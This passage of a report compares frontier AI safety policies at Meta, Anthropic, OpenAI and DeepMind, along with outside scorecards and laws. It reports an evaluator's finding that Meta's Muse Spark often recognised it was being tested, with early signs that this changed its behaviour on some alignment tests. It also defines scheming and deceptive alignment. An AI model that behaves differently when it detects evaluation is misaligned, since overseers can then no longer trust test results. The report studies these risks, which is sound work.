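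Stein-Perlman's point exposes a gap in Meta's argument about transparency, though he wasn't replying to it. Researchers can examine an open model because they can download and run it, but the same access lets attackers retrain it. Meta now plans to account for such retraining before it releases a model openly.

### Named officers and public reports

The 2026 framework answers several of the complaints about accountability.

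| | 2025 framework | 2026 framework |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves a release | An unnamed leadership team | The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk |
| Publication of test results | No firm promise | A preparedness report for each frontier release |
| Review of the policy | No schedule | At least once a year |
| Explanation of changes | No promise | A change log with justifications |
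| Reports of violations by staff | No procedure | A confidential procedure, still in development |
| Independent audit | None | None |

The preparedness reports are probably the most important addition. Meta promises to use them to compare each model with similar ones and to justify its release decision. It may remove trade secrets but will explain any removals as far as it safely can. Meta also broadened the definition of frontier AI to include any model likely to be more capable than its existing ones in one of the risk areas. Under these rules, Meta would probably have had to publish its results for Llama 4.

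Kahn reported that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Meta's Muse Spark recognised it was being tested more often than any other model Apollo had observed. Test results are less reliable if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, and Meta lists failure of tests to predict real behaviour among its loss-of-control scenarios. Meta's follow-up found early evidence that this awareness might affect behaviour in a small subset of alignment tests, but Meta concluded that this was "not a blocking concern for release". Outsiders can dispute that conclusion because Meta disclosed the finding, but only Meta decided whether to release the model.

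The two officers are also less independent than their titles might suggest. The Chief AI Officer, Alexandr Wang, leads Meta Superintelligence Labs, which built Muse Spark, and he supervises the Director of Alignment and Risk. Meta says in one passage that either officer can approve a deployment, but in another it requires the Chief AI Officer's approval. It doesn't say that the director can overrule Wang. Under the planned whistleblower procedure, all reports eventually go to both officers and an internal governance team, so Wang would receive any report that he had ignored the framework. Meta promises to protect employees who make reports from retaliation and to keep them anonymous if they wish. Meta's board oversees compliance, but Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, controls most of the shareholder votes.

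Meta still needs no special procedure to loosen the policy; the same two officers confirm any change, stricter or weaker. Meta promised to justify its changes in the log, but in the first entry it mostly describes them. For example, it says it replaced "Stop" with "Develop with Mitigations" at the critical level but doesn't explain why.

Mowshowitz doesn't appear to have published a response to the rewrite, and AI Lab Watch was no longer active when it came out.

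### Outside enforcement and the first open release

Since January 2026, California has had some power to enforce these policies. Senate Bill 53, which METR covers in its survey, lets the state's attorney general seek up to $1 million per violation when a large frontier developer fails to follow its own framework. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about compliance, and requires developers to review their frameworks yearly and publish a justification for any material change. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Meta used almost the same computing threshold in its 2026 definition of frontier AI, which suggests it expects the law to apply.

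The law gives the promises more force, but a million dollars is a small sum for Meta. California mostly enforces what each company chose to write, so a vague promise remains hard to enforce. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that legislation now draws on these documents, which makes loose wording a problem for regulators as well as critics. A court might have to decide what "commercially practicable" means. California's law doesn't require an independent audit or official approval before a release. The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission powers to demand information about the most capable models and to fine their developers, but Meta declined in July 2025 to sign the code of practice that explains how to comply.

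Meta has released at least one model with open weights since the rewrite. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) announced the August 10 release of a 30-billion-parameter model that people can run on their own computers. Verdict reported that Meta had evaluated it under the 2026 framework and assessed it for open release in all the relevant categories. Meta trained the model partly to imitate the outputs of Muse Spark, whose chemical and biological risk it had rated high before mitigation. Outsiders would therefore want to know how much dangerous knowledge the smaller model picked up, and how much it could regain through retraining. Meta might not have to publish a full preparedness report answering those questions, because a model weaker than Muse Spark may not count as frontier AI.

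The same day, Meta promised to publish the weights of the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). It is unclear whether Meta did.

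## How the critics compared Meta with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Stein-Perlman and Mowshowitz both ranked Meta below Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but neither thought the other three had adequate policies. They found some of Meta's faults in those policies too. By mid-2026, all four companies had weakened earlier commitments.

### The policies in 2025

In February 2025 Stein-Perlman compared Meta's framework mainly with OpenAI's policy, which he thought had the same high-level commitments and the same weak stop condition. OpenAI was then using a policy from December 2023, which it replaced in April 2025 with the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025), Stein-Perlman found the new version better organised, but complained that OpenAI promised to "sufficiently minimize" a risk without defining how much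 was enough. He expected OpenAI's leaders to do whatever they wanted. He added that other companies' frameworks were "quite inadequate too".

Mowshowitz compared Meta with Google DeepMind, which published version 2.0 of its policy the same week. DeepMind set thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research, including one at roughly double the 2024 rate of progress. It also added the risk of deceptive alignment, in which a model pretends to share its developers' goals while working against their control. Mowshowitz thought Meta would respond to that danger by asking which specific catastrophe it leads to, which he considered the wrong question. He also credited DeepMind with acting well before a model becomes dangerous, naming a council to review how it carried out the policy, and planning to tell governments about serious risks.

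He still criticized DeepMind for dropping a fixed schedule for repeating its tests. Its thresholds for cyberattacks and weapons also seemed too high to him, and its security requirements too low. He thought no company had a sufficient framework, though OpenAI and Anthropic were further along. He also thought such policies work only if the people at the company genuinely want to be safe, and that Anthropic had a huge advantage there. His ranking therefore depends partly on his trust in each company, and Meta could not have changed that trust by writing a better document.

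The LessWrong commenter who mocked Meta's phrase "commercially practicable" made a similar complaint about DeepMind, which had written that it might adopt its own protocols only if other companies adopted similar ones. He asked whether policies with such disclaimers fulfilled the promises made in Seoul.

The table shows the versions that METR compared in December 2025, after Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind had revised their policies.

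| | Risks covered | When development stops | Who decides | How the policy changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; automated AI research; cyberattacks | Training pauses if a model needs stronger protection against theft than Anthropic has in place | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board approves changes |
| OpenAI, version 2 | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | At the critical level, until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Chief executive or someone the chief executive names | Leadership decides |
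| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; manipulation; automated AI research; misalignment | No fixed stop; DeepMind continues if it judges the risk acceptable | Internal councils review | Periodic updates |
| Meta, 2025 framework | Cyberattacks; chemical and biological weapons | At the critical level, if Meta cannot mitigate the risk | Unnamed leadership team | No special procedure |

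Meta covered the fewest risks and said the least about who makes decisions, but its condition for stopping work was not obviously the weakest. DeepMind had no fixed condition, and OpenAI could resume work once it had "specified" safeguards, much as Meta could once it had "identified" mitigations.

Unlike Meta, OpenAI and DeepMind didn't use a rising baseline to measure how much a model helps with weapons. OpenAI compared its models with the tools available in 2021, and DeepMind used a baseline without generative AI. However, OpenAI allowed itself to relax its safeguards if a competitor's system was already just as dangerous, provided it said so publicly and remained more protective than the competitor. Stein-Perlman liked those conditions but didn't trust OpenAI to keep to them.

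### The AI Lab Watch scorecard

Stein-Perlman made his most direct comparison in the scorecard he rebuilt for AI Lab Watch in May 2025. He scored companies mostly on what they did and published, such as testing their models and sharing safety research, and had no separate category for written policies. These were the scores on July 13, 2025, in percent:

| Category | Weight | Anthropic | DeepMind | OpenAI | Meta |
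|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27 | 44 | 29 | 32 | 1 |
| Scheming risk prevention | 21 | 3 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Boosting safety research | 14 | 68 | 56 | 37 | 28 |
| Misuse prevention | 12 | 12 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Preparation for extreme security | 12 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Sharing information about risks | 8 | 35 | 13 | 32 | 0 |
| Planning | 6 | 14 | 26 | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted total | 100 | 27 | 21 | 17 | 5 |

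"Scheming" means that a model fakes good behaviour and undermines safety measures to gain power. "Extreme security" means protecting a model's weights even from the most capable state hackers. Stein-Perlman updated the site until September, so his final scores may differ a little from these.

Most of Meta's total came from safety research, which contributed 3.9 points (28% of 14). The other six categories together contributed only 0.7. Meta had published its framework five months earlier, but the framework seems to have added almost nothing to Meta's score.

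Stein-Perlman said the weights and many of the scores were judgment calls. No choice of weights could have put Meta ahead of OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind, because it came last or tied for last in every category. Anthropic's lead over DeepMind depends more on the weights, since DeepMind scored higher in three categories.

The scores within each category are easier to dispute. Stein-Perlman relied on public information, so a company that tested a model but kept the results private, as Meta did with Llama 4, got little credit. He also judged misuse prevention by how well companies prepared to protect models offered through their own servers, which is a poor fit for a company that mostly published its weights. In 2024, a commenter on the site's original version had already objected that it penalised open release when nobody had shown that open release was bad.

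In the comments on *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works at Anthropic, asked why the site had so many numbers given that Stein-Perlman had admitted he didn't feel great about them. Another commenter, Anders Lindström, thought it silly to base a score on guesswork and asked what 100%, 50% or 37% would mean. Stein-Perlman replied to Hatfield-Dodds that the numbers were much better than nothing and conveyed real information. One of the site's designers added that they helped readers find the interesting parts of what would otherwise be a mass of prose.

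Lindström was right to ask, because a score of 37% has no obvious meaning on its own, though a company that did everything on Stein-Perlman's list would presumably score 100%. The numbers are more useful for comparing companies. Stein-Perlman wrote on the site that he endorsed "the words more than the numbers".

### What Stein-Perlman held against the leaders

Anthropic's 27% was a low score, and Stein-Perlman criticised the three leading companies for much of that summer. In June 2025 he argued that their reports on dangerous capabilities mostly failed to explain why the results showed that their models were safe.

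OpenAI's biology tests of its model o3 were one of his examples. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, a capability that would put them over its high threshold. It published results from four tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. On one, o3 did so well that OpenAI said the test was nearing saturation, meaning it would soon be too easy to distinguish between strong models. On the other three, o3 matched or clearly beat human experts. These results look like evidence of danger, yet OpenAI placed o3 below the threshold without explaining why, or what result would have changed its mind. OpenAI may have thought that written tests are a poor guide to how a novice would do in a real laboratory, but readers couldn't tell whether that was its reason.

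He also thought the companies were underestimating their models by testing them badly. DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, based on a single attempt at each task. When it recalculated the score to allow several attempts, it got about 0.72.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, grades AI companies in its *AI Safety Index*. In July 2025, a reviewer for the index made much the same complaint, finding that the reasoning connecting a test to the risk was "usually absent".

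In August Stein-Perlman turned to security. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind had by then all acknowledged that their most powerful models might help people make biological weapons, so it mattered whether criminals could steal the weights. He thought current models needed level 3 protection on a scale from the research organisation RAND, where level 5 is the strongest.

| Company | What it said about its security | Stein-Perlman's view |
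|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Highly protected against most attackers, including organised cybercriminals | Adequate if true, but the standard excludes many insiders |
| OpenAI | Risks "sufficiently minimized" | No substantive evidence; probably slightly above level 2 |
| DeepMind | Level 2 | Believable but inadequate |

He was especially suspicious of Anthropic's exclusion because the company had added it just before the standard took effect. Many employees could access systems that handle the weights, and an outsider might hack one of them. He presumed that Anthropic had changed the standard because it couldn't meet the old one.

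Stein-Perlman wrote much less about Meta than about Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In July 2025 he said there was less to write about at Meta and at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and that in xAI's case this was because it did so little on safety. The other three had published test results and security claims that he could criticize. Ranking the companies by the number of his criticisms would therefore be misleading, because the most open ones would come last.

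One commenter doubted that comparing companies this way was useful. He thought their safety policies were mostly powerless, and that some served to make the companies look safe. He cared more about whether a company spoke openly about catastrophic risk and supported serious regulation. Stein-Perlman agreed that the policies were weak but thought they were still evidence of whether a company took the problem seriously. They disagreed more deeply about whether anything a company might plausibly do would make much smarter AI safe. The commenter thought almost nothing would, so he cared little about differences in preparation, while Stein-Perlman thought preparation could help, so he had reason to rank companies on it.

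### What happened to the promises to stop

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable. Anthropic dropped that unconditional promise in version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026.

The current version (3.4) of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it can't commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own. It argues that if it paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It concedes that this situation has not yet arisen.

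Anthropic still promises to delay development in some circumstances. For example, it would delay if it had, or would soon have, a model that could largely automate AI research and there was clear evidence that no competitor would have one soon. It would then wait until it had a strong argument that it had contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer had a significant lead. In a close race, it would probably rarely have such evidence about its competitors.

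Mowshowitz, who had trusted Anthropic more than the others, wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, was more favourable in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It preferred honesty about a company's constraints to commitments the company wouldn't keep, but worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own. In August 2025, Stein-Perlman had accepted part of Anthropic's reasoning, writing that even a safety-focused company shouldn't adopt the highest level of security alone, partly because less careful companies would rush it.

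Anthropic remains stricter than Meta about procedure. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company's mission, must both approve any decision that relies heavily on competitors' models also being dangerous. Anthropic also promises a yearly outside review of whether it followed its main procedures, while Meta has no independent audit. But Anthropic still loosened its policy even though changes required board approval, a requirement Meta lacked.

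OpenAI kept its 2025 policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, as the foundation of its approach when it published a separate document in May 2026 on complying with new laws in California and Europe (OpenAI, 2026). That August it had to apply the framework's critical level, because it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was developing, had reached that level for cyberattacks, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model at that level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

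OpenAI introduced stricter controls for Astra, such as isolated test environments and better protection for the weights, and paused only the internal activities that did not yet meet them. This may have satisfied its policy, because OpenAI had promised to halt only until it had specified adequate safeguards, and it had not confirmed that Astra was critical. But Stein-Perlman had pointed out in April 2025 that OpenAI had not worked out what it would do at the critical level. By waiting until it had Astra, OpenAI gave up much of the benefit of deciding in advance. Still, it paused some work because of its own threshold and told the public within a day.

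DeepMind's current policy is version 3.1, from April 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), DeepMind has effectively abandoned the promises to pause that it made in earlier versions. The institute found that Meta had also retreated, and that OpenAI did so in 2025 by adding its clause about competitors. One of the institute's reviewers blamed Anthropic's retreat for undermining safety frameworks "across the board".

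### Meta's rise in the 2026 index

Meta rose from sixth place to fourth in the same index. The scores run from 0 to 4.3, like American university grades. The December figures come from the winter edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

| | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
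| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |

Meta passed xAI and the Chinese company Z.ai. Both companies' scores fell, but Meta's new score was higher than their old ones too. Meta gained little on the leaders. It was 0.70 points behind DeepMind in July 2025 and 0.69 behind a year later.

Meta improved mostly in areas affected by its new framework and published test results. Meta's grade for safety frameworks rose from D+ to C-, one step below DeepMind's C, and its grade for sharing information rose from D- to D+. Its grade for current harms fell from D+ to D-, and it again failed on existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI at least as capable as people.

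Meta's 5% on AI Lab Watch and its later 1.32 out of 4.3 from the institute measure different things, so the difference between them does not show a large improvement. In July 2025, when Stein-Perlman gave Meta 5%, the institute gave it 1.06, about a quarter of the maximum. Stein-Perlman worked alone and scored preparation for extreme risks. For the 2026 index, seven experts graded companies on 37 indicators, including user privacy, watermarks, military contracts and protection for whistleblowers. The experts chose their own weights within each of six areas, and the institute averaged the results. A company can earn a fair part of its grade for things that have little to do with catastrophic risk.

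The institute also used AI Lab Watch's records of published safety research, so the two rankings are not fully independent. In July 2025, the institute ranked OpenAI above DeepMind and xAI above Meta, while Stein-Perlman ranked both pairs the other way round. Both rankings put Meta well behind the three leaders.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* noted that the institute has long pushed for strong action on catastrophic risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. Mistral, the French company that came last in the index, told Axios that it penalised companies that release their models' weights. That complaint applies less to Meta's 2026 grade because Meta's leading model at the time, Muse Spark, was closed.

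The reviewers praised Meta's analysis of how people might misuse its models. They objected that Meta had narrowed the risks it would consider, had not disclosed its thresholds and had given its board no power over releases. The complaint about thresholds is fair for biology but too broad for cyberattacks, where Meta had published the test scores that trigger a high rating.
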